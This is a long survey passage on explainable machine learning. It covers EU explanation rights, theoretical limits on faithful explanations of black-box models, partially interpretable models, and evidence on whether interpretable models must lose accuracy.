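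According to the Court of Justice, both demands exist so that the person can understand the decision and challenge it. In terms of the experiments above, a customer has to be able to use an explanation, not just find it satisfying. For instance, it should let her notice that the company has the wrong income on file or that a small change in her data would have reversed the decision. A company could test this by explaining to people decisions that contain deliberate errors and counting how many errors they find.

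The GDPR rules at issue cover only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. The organization that uses the system must explain the decision, and the developer must supply the information needed to do so. The right to an explanation applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but not to safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

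It is uncertain whether people can already rely on Article 86, the right to an explanation. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act's timetable through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Under the amended Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the parts with a later date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Until then, a company could argue that no credit-scoring system counts as high-risk and that it therefore owes no explanation under Article 86.

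## Can an explanation be both simple and completely faithful?

European law calls for explanations that are faithful and comprehensible, but Rudin doubts that any explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, writing that "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would equal it, and nobody would need the black box any more. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs, and its readers may not know which.

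Some explanations match the model perfectly. Craven's three rules give the same output as his small network on all 32 inputs, and a born-again tree gives the same output as the forest it replaces. Rudin argues that in such a case the original model was interpretable. This is true of what the model computes, but not of the form in which people first had it, because nobody could read Craven's rules off a table of weights without working them out. A perfect explanation therefore makes the black box redundant only once someone has found it. People may also need the black box to get a readable version, since TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees grown directly from the same data.

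The dilemma therefore matters most for black boxes whose behavior is too complicated for any short description. To identify them, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how someone wrote the model.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Writing "01" a million times gives two million characters, but a one-line program can print them. A record of two million coin flips is just as long, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it, because there are too few short programs for every string to have one. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, and fewer than one in a thousand of them can have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

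The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the model's output for every input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this length to measure the complexity of both black boxes and explanations. The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because adding a translator lets a program written in one language run on a machine built for another. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so it is useful for proofs but not for scoring actual proxies.

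### How much a simpler explanation must get wrong

Let *K*(*f*) be the complexity of a black box *f*, and *K*(*g*) the complexity of an explanation *g*. Rao proves that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, *f* and *g* give different outputs on at least one input. If *g* matched *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*).

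This result follows entirely from the definitions. "Simpler than the black box" means simpler than the simplest program that does what the black box does, so no such explanation can do the same thing. The theorem doesn't rule out a short, perfect explanation of an enormous network, because the network may be computing something simple in a complicated way.

We also can't tell from the theorem how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a black box with 1,000 yes/no features follows a one-line rule except on one arbitrary combination of feature values. A program for the black box has to specify that combination, which usually takes about 1,000 bits. The one-line rule is therefore much simpler, but it is wrong on only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

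Rao gets larger errors for functions that have no pattern at all. With *n* yes/no features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and we can create a patternless black box by flipping a coin to choose the output for each one. Rao states that for almost any such function, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could store the outputs for 60% of the inputs, answer "yes" for the rest, and be wrong on only about 20%.

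Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the table. With 20 features, that is roughly 189,000 bits, far more than most people would read. So no readable explanation of a patternless function can be even moderately faithful. But a model that predicts well on new cases must have captured some pattern, so this result has little bearing on the black boxes people want explained.

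Rao also compares global and local explanations of smooth functions, whose outputs can't change faster than some fixed rate. One way to explain such a function is to divide the inputs into small cells and give one output for each. To halve the error, we have to halve the width of the cells along every feature. With 10 features, that multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

According to Rao, the complexity of a local explanation grows with the logarithm of the accuracy, far more slowly than that of a global explanation. The proof holds if the neighbourhood is so small that a single number describes the output well enough. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof uses cells again but doesn't count the complexity of listing their outputs. The weaker claim that a local explanation never has to be more complex than a global one is safe, because a global explanation also covers every neighbourhood.

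### When the right answers are complicated

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a less obvious limit. It connects the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the black box's task, and it applies to models that choose among outputs at random, as language models do. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

E[−log *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[*ℓ*(*X*)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)].

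*X* is an input, *Y* is an output that the environment pairs with it, and E means the average over such pairs. The other symbols are:

- *Q*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability that the black box gives to *Y*. Its negative logarithm is the log-perplexity, which is low for a good model. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits and certainty gives 0.
- *ℓ*(*X*) is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the black box does with *X*. "Completely faithful" means that a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.
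- *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *Y* when given *X*.

The small terms are twice the logarithm of *ℓ*(*X*) + 1, and a constant that is the same for every black box, input and output.

To see why the inequality holds, suppose we have a completely faithful explanation for some input. We can use it to calculate the probability of every output and give each output a code word, with shorter words for likelier outputs. A standard method needs only about −log *Q*(*Y*|*X*) bits for *Y*. Together, the explanation and the code word form a program that reconstructs *Y*, and no such program can be shorter than *C*(*Y*|*X*).

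Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, and the black box's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then average about 8,000 bits, or roughly 1,140 characters at 7 bits each.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complicated, the black box does it well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They measure interpretability by length alone, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. Since people rarely want to give up any of the first three conditions, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations are always incomplete.

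The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The 1,140 characters in the example would fit on a page. A program can always produce *Y* by containing it, so *C*(*Y*|*X*) is never much more than the length of *Y*, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than one output. A classifier that answers "yes" or "no" outputs a single bit, which is negligible beside the constant, so the inequality puts no useful limit on explanations of a model that approves loans or diagnoses patients. It can require a long explanation only if the outputs are long, like images or whole documents.

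Complicated outputs don't always require a long explanation either. Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 fair coin flips. The complexity of the right output is about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits. "Every flip is fair and independent" is a short and completely faithful explanation of this model. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the black box gives the right output a much higher probability than the output's complexity would suggest. Suzuki and Wang show that this can happen when the only right output is one long, patternless text. Any complete explanation of a model that always produces that text has to contain the text in some form.

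Suzuki and Wang also calculate how long it would take to read a language model's parameters, which together with its code are a completely faithful explanation. At 238 words a minute, day and night, a person reads about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter, so reading it would take seven years. The calculation shows that the parameters are useless as an explanation, but not that every complete explanation has to be as long.

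They acknowledge further gaps. The inequality doesn't cover explanations that are nearly but not completely faithful, which might be much shorter. It also ignores computing time, although a short program can take years to run. And nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task, so it remains a plausible hypothesis that language or image generation is complicated enough.

### The language of the explanation

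Theorists can ignore the length of a translator between two programming languages because it is small compared with a very complex model. But the translator may still be longer than anything a person wants to read, so the choice of language matters a great deal for short explanations.

The parity function on ten yes/no features outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are true and "no" otherwise. If a black box computes this function, that sentence is a simple and completely faithful explanation of it. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time, however, must test all ten on every path to match the black box, because changing any one feature changes the answer. It therefore needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

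A tree that stops one question earlier, at depth 9, agrees with the black box on only 50% of all inputs, no better than a tree with no questions. Every path in it leaves out at least one feature. Each input that reaches a leaf can therefore be paired with another that differs only in that feature, reaches the same leaf and has the opposite output. The leaf gives both inputs the same output, so it is right for exactly one of them. A linear formula does no better, because the best fit to all 1,024 inputs gives every feature a weight of zero.

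The tree becomes much smaller if it can use TREPAN's *m*-of-*n* questions:

| Form of the explanation | Size of an exact explanation |
|---|---|
| Tree that asks about one feature at a time | 1,024 leaves, 10 questions per case |
| Tree that asks whether at least *m* of the 10 features are true | 11 leaves, at most 4 questions per case |
| English | One sentence |

Few practical models are likely to compute parity, but any black box in which the effect of one feature depends on many others can also require a very large tree. So if the smallest faithful tree is huge, the black box may be complicated, or a tree may be the wrong way to describe it. But a richer language gives a program more candidate explanations to search through and the reader more terms to understand. In the experiments with aliens, extra terms slowed people down more than extra lines did.

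### How deep a tree has to be

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study which black boxes a shallow tree can approximate, given the questions it is allowed to ask. Their main example is a black box with two features that outputs "yes" for points inside a disk. What a tree can achieve depends on its questions and on where the cases lie:

- If the tree can ask only about a point's horizontal position, it can't distinguish points that lie directly above one another. For some sets of cases, its error stays large no matter how many questions it asks.
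- If the tree can ask which side of any straight line a point is on, it can get as close to the disk as anyone likes. But it should need more lines as the cases crowd closer to the disk's edge, so no limit on its depth works for every set of cases.
- If there are no cases in a narrow ring around the disk, the tree can use lines that form a polygon inside the ring. A fixed number of questions is then enough for every set of cases.

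A narrower ring requires more lines. If its width is a tenth of the disk's radius, a polygon with 8 sides fits, and if its width is a hundredth, the polygon needs 23.

Bressan and colleagues prove that, for any reasonably simple set of questions, every black box behaves in one of these three ways. If there is a limit on the tree's depth that depends only on the fidelity we want, then a single limit works for every level of fidelity. This rules out cases in between, where such a limit exists but the tree has to get gradually deeper as we demand more fidelity.

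The proof combines weak trees into a strong one. If, for every set of cases, some tree of a given depth does slightly better than guessing, then a vote among a fixed number of such trees can be right on every case in a finite sample. A single deeper tree can compute the result of that vote by applying all their tests in turn.

Even with a fixed limit on its depth, a tree can be far too large for a person to read. Ten questions are enough to determine the parity of ten features, so parity belongs with the ring example, but its tree has 1,024 leaves. For more complicated sets of questions, Bressan and colleagues prove that the depth grows at most with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. But if three-question trees are right on 60% of cases, their formula guarantees 95% fidelity only at a depth of several hundred questions. They also prove only that suitable trees exist and don't consider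 how hard it is to find them.

### Exact explanations for some of the cases

Rudin's argument and the information-theoretic limits concern explanations that give an output for every input, but an explanation can cover only some inputs. For example, "The bank refuses everyone with an income below €20,000" can be exactly true even though it leaves open what happens to everyone else.

Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) build a system around this idea in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*. A short list of rules handles the cases it can and passes the rest to a black box. In their mammogram example, one rule classifies a round mass with a clearly defined margin as benign. Three rules handle 63% of the test cases. The whole system is right 79% of the time, within one percentage point of the neural network on its own.

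The explanations are faithful because the rules determine the decisions rather than approximate them. Everyone to whom an explanation applies gets the same output. Frost and colleagues contrast this with Anchor, whose rules only make an output very likely. Anchor might attribute one applicant's refusal to her income of 15,000, although the bank lent to somebody who earns 10,000.

Their program builds the list one rule at a time, each time picking the rule with the lowest share of mistakes among those that cover enough of the remaining cases. If the best possible list has *k* rules, covers a share *c* of the cases and is wrong on a share *b* of those it covers, the program finds a list with at most 4*k* rules, coverage of at least *c*/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4*b*. Under this loose guarantee, if five rules could cover 60% of cases with 5% mistakes, the program might return 20 rules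 that cover 30% with 20% mistakes. These bounds describe the worst case on the training data, so actual lists may be much better.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does the same with trees. Each leaf either gives an output or defers to the black box. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf, and the tree would get 20 of them wrong while the black box would get 8 wrong. If we count each deferred case as 0.05 of a mistake, deferring counts as 8 + 5 = 13 mistakes, which is fewer than 20, so the leaf defers. If we care more about explanations and count each deferred case as 0.15, deferring counts as 8 + 15 = 23 mistakes, so the leaf gives its own output.

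Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways to build such trees. The simplest method grows an ordinary tree, then chooses which leaves should defer. Across 15 real datasets, its error was on average within 0.6 percentage points of the error of the other two methods, which account for deferral from the start. Accounting for deferral from the start did help on artificial data where the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

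They also tried the approach on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One model turns each photograph into a list of concepts that people understand, and a tree of depth 8 classifies the bird from those concepts or defers. The system was as accurate as one that used a network with 60,000 parameters in place of the tree, and it gave exact explanations for 57% of the data. These explanations start from the concepts, so how the first model recognized them in the photograph may remain unknown.

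Both systems replace the black box in some cases, so they suit a hospital that can change its own software. They don't help an outsider who wants to know why an existing model made a decision. People whose cases still go to the black box get no explanation, which would be hard to defend where everyone has a right to one.

An outsider can still limit an explanation to what matters for a particular purpose, as Suzuki and Wang recommend. Someone who wants to change the parity model's output needs to know only that changing any single feature reverses it. It would have helped the Austrian phone customer to know how different her data had to be for the company to accept her. Neither explanation describes the whole model, but both can be completely true. However, a company may choose true statements that make its model look better than it is.

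### Explanations as idealizations

Some philosophers reply to Rudin that an explanation can be false in places and still help people understand. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not traditionally required explanations to be strictly true. Scientists deliberately build false assumptions, called idealizations, into their models. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No gas is like that, but the law predicts the pressure of most gases well under ordinary conditions and shows that pressure depends on temperature and volume.

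Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends proxies on these grounds. In his conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, he describes a good explanation as one that puts the people concerned in a position to understand why the system made a decision. When things go well, a proxy can do this by serving as an idealized representation of the black box. Fleisher doesn't think the proxy needs perfect fidelity or an algorithm similar to the black box's. The philosopher Andrés Páez had argued in 2019 that explanations of AI should aim at understanding, which lets us relax the demand that they be strictly true.

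This is a good answer to the claim that any error makes a proxy worthless. But some idealizations are bad, as an example in *SIDEs* shows. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it overestimated how much of the pollution came from farms and underestimated how much came from highways, so the assumption had to be dropped.

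The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be the problem. The most likely difference is that the nitrogen model distorted what people wanted to learn from it, which was how much each source contributed. The gas law's false assumptions have little effect on the pressures people use it to calculate.

We can apply the same test to proxies. The linear formula 2*x*1 + *x*2 − 2 is a good idealization of *x*1·*x*2 for someone who wants to know the effect of small changes near (1, 2). It is wrong elsewhere, but that doesn't affect her question. In the hospital example, the black box refers patients over 65 for a test, while the proxy refers retired patients. A manager who wants to forecast the number of tests can use the proxy, since the two nearly always agree. But the proxy would give the wrong answer to a patient of 60 who asks whether retiring would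 get her a referral.

Idealization therefore doesn't excuse a proxy that gives the wrong reasons to someone who wants the real ones. Fleisher is right that a proxy doesn't need to follow the same steps as the black box. But if people are going to use it to challenge or change a decision, it must respond to the same features in roughly the same way.

People also need to know where an idealization stops working. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressures, and have better equations for those conditions. Schwartz and colleagues object that users of local proxies typically don't know how accurate the proxy is or where it holds. Someone with query access can partly fix this by testing the proxy at increasing distances from the case and reporting where it starts to fail. A bank could tell an applicant that its explanation matched the model in every test with incomes between €18,000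 and €25,000, and that she shouldn't rely on it outside that range.

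## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

A proxy loses fidelity because it is simpler than the black box it imitates. Another way to get a readable model is to train one on the true answers and use it in place of the black box. Fidelity then no longer matters, and the only possible loss is in accuracy. If a bank's neural network predicts 90% of loan outcomes correctly and a short decision tree trained on the same loans predicts 89%, the bank loses one percentage point of accuracy by using the tree, however often the two models disagree about individual applicants.

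If interpretable models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes, most organizations could use them instead and would have no black box to explain. The evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small when the data are tables of meaningful features and the outcome is hard to predict. The evidence for a small loss is much weaker for images, language and games.

### Breiman's dilemma

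*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) traces the argument for a trade-off to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman divided statistics into two cultures. Statisticians in the first assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced the data and drew conclusions from its coefficients, often without checking how well the formula predicted. Those in the second accepted any model that predicted new cases well. Breiman preferred the second culture, but he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

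Breiman helped develop methods on both sides of the dilemma. In 1984, he and his colleagues published CART, which grows a decision tree one question at a time. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His random forests predict better, but they combine the votes of too many trees for anyone to follow. He also reported that his friends in biostatistics said doctors would choose the model they could interpret if they had to pick one.

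Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. He had found that his models with 27 to 36 features all did equally well on test data. He tried hard to improve them by adding interactions between features, but this didn't help. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

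### Rudin's reply

Rudin thinks Hoadley's result is the norm. She claims that for most tables with noisy outcomes, very sparse models do about as well as complicated black boxes. An outcome is noisy if the features don't fully determine it. For example, two loan applicants may have identical files, but only one loses her job and defaults.

She argues, in part, that Breiman compared black boxes with needlessly weak simple models. In a linear formula, each extra year of age must change the score by the same amount, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model (GAM) can fit this pattern because it gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. People can still read it by looking at one curve at a time.

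Breiman also treated CART's accuracy as the accuracy of decision trees in general. But CART, like C4.5, chooses its questions greedily and can miss better trees, as C4.5 did on Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data. Rudin points out that programs can now find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, which was not possible in 1984.

Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from repair tickets and from cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. A benchmark with a fixed dataset can't measure this benefit.

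### How noise helps simple models

Rudin bases the rest of her argument against Breiman's dilemma on another of his ideas. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. For a given class of models and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is at most θ above the lowest. If the best tree is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 21%. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,000 sparse trees within one point of the best on the COMPAS data.

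Rudin argues that if a great many models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple. Her explanation for why so many exist starts with noise.

Noise brings models closer together in accuracy. Suppose a complex model is wrong on 10% of cases and a simple one on 14%, and we flip each true answer with a probability of 20%. A model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the answer stayed the same, or if it was right and the answer flipped. The complex model's error becomes 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%, and the simple model's becomes 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.2 = 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so with a tolerance of 3 points, the simple model is now in the Rashomon set.

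How reassuring the smaller gap is depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the complex model is still 4 points better at predicting what really happened, and the recording errors only make its advantage look smaller. If the noise comes from chance events such as job losses, the smaller gap is the real difference in accuracy.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a further effect, which depends on how analysts respond to noise. It has four steps:

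1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. With more variation, models that fit the training data well are more likely to do worse on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-back data notices this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so the analyst may be able to find an even simpler one that is still good.

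The support for these steps is uneven. Semenova and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of noise. They support the second with a bound on the gap between training error and true error, but the bound contains quantities that nobody can observe. They tested the third on four datasets, where the best depth for CART's trees fell as they added noise. They prove the fourth for trees, assuming that every leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly and that enough features are useless on their own. They also measured the share of models that were good on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the trees got deeper or the linear formulas got longer.

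In another experiment, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the answers in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one.

Simple models catch up in the third step, which depends on how much data the analyst has. A complex model trained on 1,000 loans may learn accidents of the sample, while one trained on ten million can learn subtle patterns despite the noise. Parikh similarly argues that the part of the Rashomon effect that comes from noise and limited data shrinks as the data grow. We should therefore expect readable models to do worse relative to complex ones on very large datasets.

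### From many good models to a simple one

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives two arguments that a large set of good models probably contains some simple ones.

In the first, they imagine that the simple models are scattered at random among the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 simple models, and 0.0053% of all models in the complex class are good. The chance that none of the simple models is good is (1 − 0.000053)^100,000, or about 0.5%. So even this tiny share of good models would almost guarantee a good simple one.

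They admit that random scattering is artificial. They also drew random decision trees with seven levels of questions for 38 datasets and counted a tree as good if its error was within 5 points of the lowest that any of five algorithms achieved. The shares of good trees were much smaller than 0.0053%, and even the shares they call large were only around 10⁻³⁷%.

These figures are less discouraging than they look. A tree with seven levels has 128 leaves, and if we choose the output of each leaf by flipping a coin, the chance of getting the best output in all of them is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. This is almost exactly the largest share in their examples. If we divide each measured share by this number, we get roughly the proportion of random sets of questions that make a good tree once every leaf has its best output:

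| Dataset | Measured share of good trees | Share of random question sets that work |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ % | about 100% |
| Voting | 2.22 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 75% |
| HTRU 2 | 1.75 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 59% |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.37 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 47% |
| Banknote | 8.95 × 10⁻⁴¹ % | 0.03% |
| MNIST (4 or 9), Monks-2, Eye State | below 1.18 × 10⁻⁴² % | below 0.0004% |

On the Credit Card data, then, a small tree can use almost any questions and still come close to the best accuracy. This may be because the features don't reveal much about the outcome, which can make the Rashomon set large. If 80% of customers repay and the best model is right on 82% of cases, a tree that always predicts "repay" is within 5 points of the best. When the features are this uninformative, a complex model isn't worth having either.

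The second argument replaces random scattering with the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If models with similar outputs also have similar errors, these simple models are nearly as good. A larger Rashomon set has room for more separate neighbourhoods, so it contains more simple models. But under this assumption, a single good complex model is enough to guarantee a good simple one, provided the two are close enough, so the size of the set affects only how many good simple models there are.

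Even when the data are noisy, every shallow tree may be much less accurate than the best model. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten yes/no features (whether the number of yeses is odd or even), but is randomly flipped 20% of the time. The parity rule is right in 80% of cases, but a tree that checks at most nine features per case does no better than guessing. Without noise, the parity rule would be right every time, so noise narrows the gap, but it doesn't make any shallow tree accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that it is easy to construct problems with extremely small Rashomon sets, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones.

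### What the comparisons show

Since the theory can't guarantee that a good simple model exists for a given dataset, we have to compare models on real data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five algorithms on their 38 datasets. They treated logistic regression and CART as simple, and random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines as complex. Wherever the Rashomon set was large, the accuracies of all five were within about 5 percentage points of each other.

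On small datasets, the results were unpredictable. All five algorithms did well on Banknote, but they differed widely on Monks-2, an artificial problem in which the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six features have their first value. This rule is easy to understand but awkward to express as a linear formula or a small tree.

A margin of 5 points is generous, because a model that is wrong on 15% of cases makes 50% more errors than one that is wrong on 10%. These results therefore show that simple models are often competitive, but not that using them involves no loss of accuracy.

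*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), an earlier version of the work, adds evidence from 52 datasets. On all of them, training error first fell and then levelled off as the trees got deeper or the polynomials' degree increased. However, the error may level off only after the model has become too complex for a person to read.

Logistic regression, a readable model, outperformed a neural network and a random forest on a dataset of credit applications from FICO (formerly Fair Isaac). Parikh reports AUCs of 0.801, 0.792 and 0.757, respectively. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But models that do similarly well on these data can depend on different features. Shuffling the values of an outside risk estimate increased the error of boosted trees by 18%,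 while the logistic regression depended most on how much of their available credit people were using.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent benchmark of readable models, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used real tabular data, testing nine methods on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number and seven methods on 79 with a yes/no outcome. They tuned every method and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels so that people could read them. The benchmark doesn't include any black boxes, so it can't directly measure the trade-off between readability and accuracy.

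It does show how much accuracy depends on which readable model we choose. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of GAM, did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came next, along with two other flexible methods. Ordinary linear regression was in the bottom group. Anyone who compares a black box only with linear regression will therefore tend to exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, as Rudin says Breiman did.

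For yes/no outcomes, explainable boosting machines performed slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes performed clearly worse, but the results for the rest overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them reliably. The results for trees only partly support Rudin's criticism of CART. On these datasets, optimized trees were much smaller than greedy ones, and so easier to read, but their accuracy was about the same or slightly lower, and they took about a hundred times longer to train.

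Billa and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, though it concentrated on GAMs.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) compares readable models with recent black boxes on two large tables. One describes 165,034 bank customers, some of whom left the bank. The other has about 9.8 million records of whether a user of Kuaishou, a Chinese live-streaming platform, clicked on a stream. Half of these records are clicks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

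| Data | Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | Sparse decision tree | Yes | 85.2% | 0.892 |
| Bank customers | TabTransformer (neural network) | No | 82.5% | 0.898 |
| Bank customers | TabPFN-3 (neural network) | No | 83.5% | 0.901 |
| Bank customers | Winner of a public competition | No | 90.2% | 0.906 |
| Clicks | Logistic regression | Yes | 74.8% | 0.798 |
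| Clicks | Boosted trees | No | 75.2% | 0.821 |
| Clicks | DCNv2 (neural network for predicting clicks) | No | 76.1% | 0.833 |

On the bank data, the sparse tree was more accurate than both neural networks, although the networks ranked customers slightly better. The competition winner was 5 points more accurate than the tree. On the click data, logistic regression was 1.3 points behind the best black box. A GAM might have closed part of that gap, but the result also fits the expectation that complex models benefit more than simple ones from millions of examples.

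These comparisons support a weaker claim than Rudin's. On noisy tabular data, interpretable models are often a point or two less accurate than black boxes and sometimes just as accurate, but a highly tuned black box can still have a larger advantage.

### Images, language and games

Rudin limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes. She contrasts these with problems such as image recognition, where the input determines the answer, for example whether a photograph contains a chair. A good enough model can be right nearly every time on such problems, and each improvement is real. She accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. Games like chess are also free of noise in this sense, since the position and the rules determine which moves are best. Parikh agrees that accuracy and simplicity conflict when a complicated function without noise produces the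 answers.

Language does not fit this division well. Rudin classes it as free of noise, which is reasonable for questions with definite answers. But language models learn by predicting the next word, which is very noisy because many different words could follow "She opened the". Large networks are still far better at this than any model a person could read, so noise alone does not make simple models competitive. The predictable part of the outcome must also be simple, or the data must be too scarce for anyone to learn the complicated part. Tables about loans or patients probably often meet one of these conditions, but the text of the internet does not.

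Images and text also lack ready-made features that mean something to people. In the experiments by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, simple algorithms distinguished handwritten 4s from 9s well, although the Rashomon set was too small to measure. But the algorithms used single pixels as features, and a single pixel means little to a person.

One way around this is to have a network recognize meaningful concepts and pass them to a readable model, as Schwartz and colleagues did with bird photographs. Only the last step is readable, so for images, making part of a system readable is more realistic than replacing all of it.

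### Can explaining make a model more accurate?

Li goes further than Rudin and claims that a model becomes more accurate when it learns to explain itself. In Li's method, RashomonLLM, a language model reads examples with their true answers and writes a numbered list of rules. It then predicts new cases, with instructions to rely strictly on those rules, and revises the rules after looking at a sample of its mistakes. The cycle repeats until the errors stop falling. Li runs this process from differently worded starting prompts, 50 by default, and keeps the statements that appear in more than half of the resulting explanations.

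The full method beat every rival on both the bank and click data. To find out why, Li removed parts of it:

| Version | Accuracy on bank customers | Accuracy on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 77.1% |
| Predictions without any explanation | 90.3% | 65.0% |
| Repeated cycles, but no revision from mistakes | 83.8% | 75.1% |
| A single pass | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| An irrelevant explanation of the same length | not tested | 71.1% |
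| Best rival | 90.2% | 76.1% |

On the bank data, the full method was 1.8 points more accurate than the same language model without explanations. But explanations from a single pass reduced the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 73.6%. Accuracy improved only after repeated corrections against the true answers, which suggests that the method works mainly by learning from its mistakes and storing the lessons as written rules.

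In the click data, for example, the first set of rules predicted a click when a user had often clicked before and owned an expensive phone. The model then revised the rules based on its mistakes, dropping the phone condition, and accuracy on 1,000 held-back records rose from 66.8% to 74.7%.

The irrelevant explanation is meant to show that the content of the rules matters, not just the extra text. It is an imperfect control because the model had instructions to rely strictly on the explanation, so an irrelevant one may have misled it. The click version without explanations was also at a disadvantage, because it made its predictions in one step and didn't go through repeated training.

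Li also uses "faithful" to mean close to the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which isn't the sense that matters for explaining a black box. It isn't surprising that a model predicts better when given a truer description of the data. But the predictions still come from a language model that nobody can read, and it may not follow the rules exactly.

We could test this by giving the final rules to an ordinary program or a person and comparing their predictions with the language model's. If the rules alone were right on 92.1% of bank customers, they would be an interpretable model that is more accurate than the black boxes, and we would no longer need the language model. If they did much worse, the language model would be using something the rules leave out. Until someone runs this test, Li's results are good evidence that written rules can help a language model predict,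 but they don't show that the language model has become interpretable.

### When to replace the black box

Replacing a black box with an interpretable model makes most sense when an organization controls its own model, has a table of features that people understand, and has to justify its decisions to the people they affect. Lending, medical risk scores and criminal justice often fit this description. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest a first step that takes little effort: run several standard algorithms and see whether they do about equally well. If they do, a search for a readable model is likely to succeed. If the complex ones are clearly better, the organization at least knows roughly how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model.

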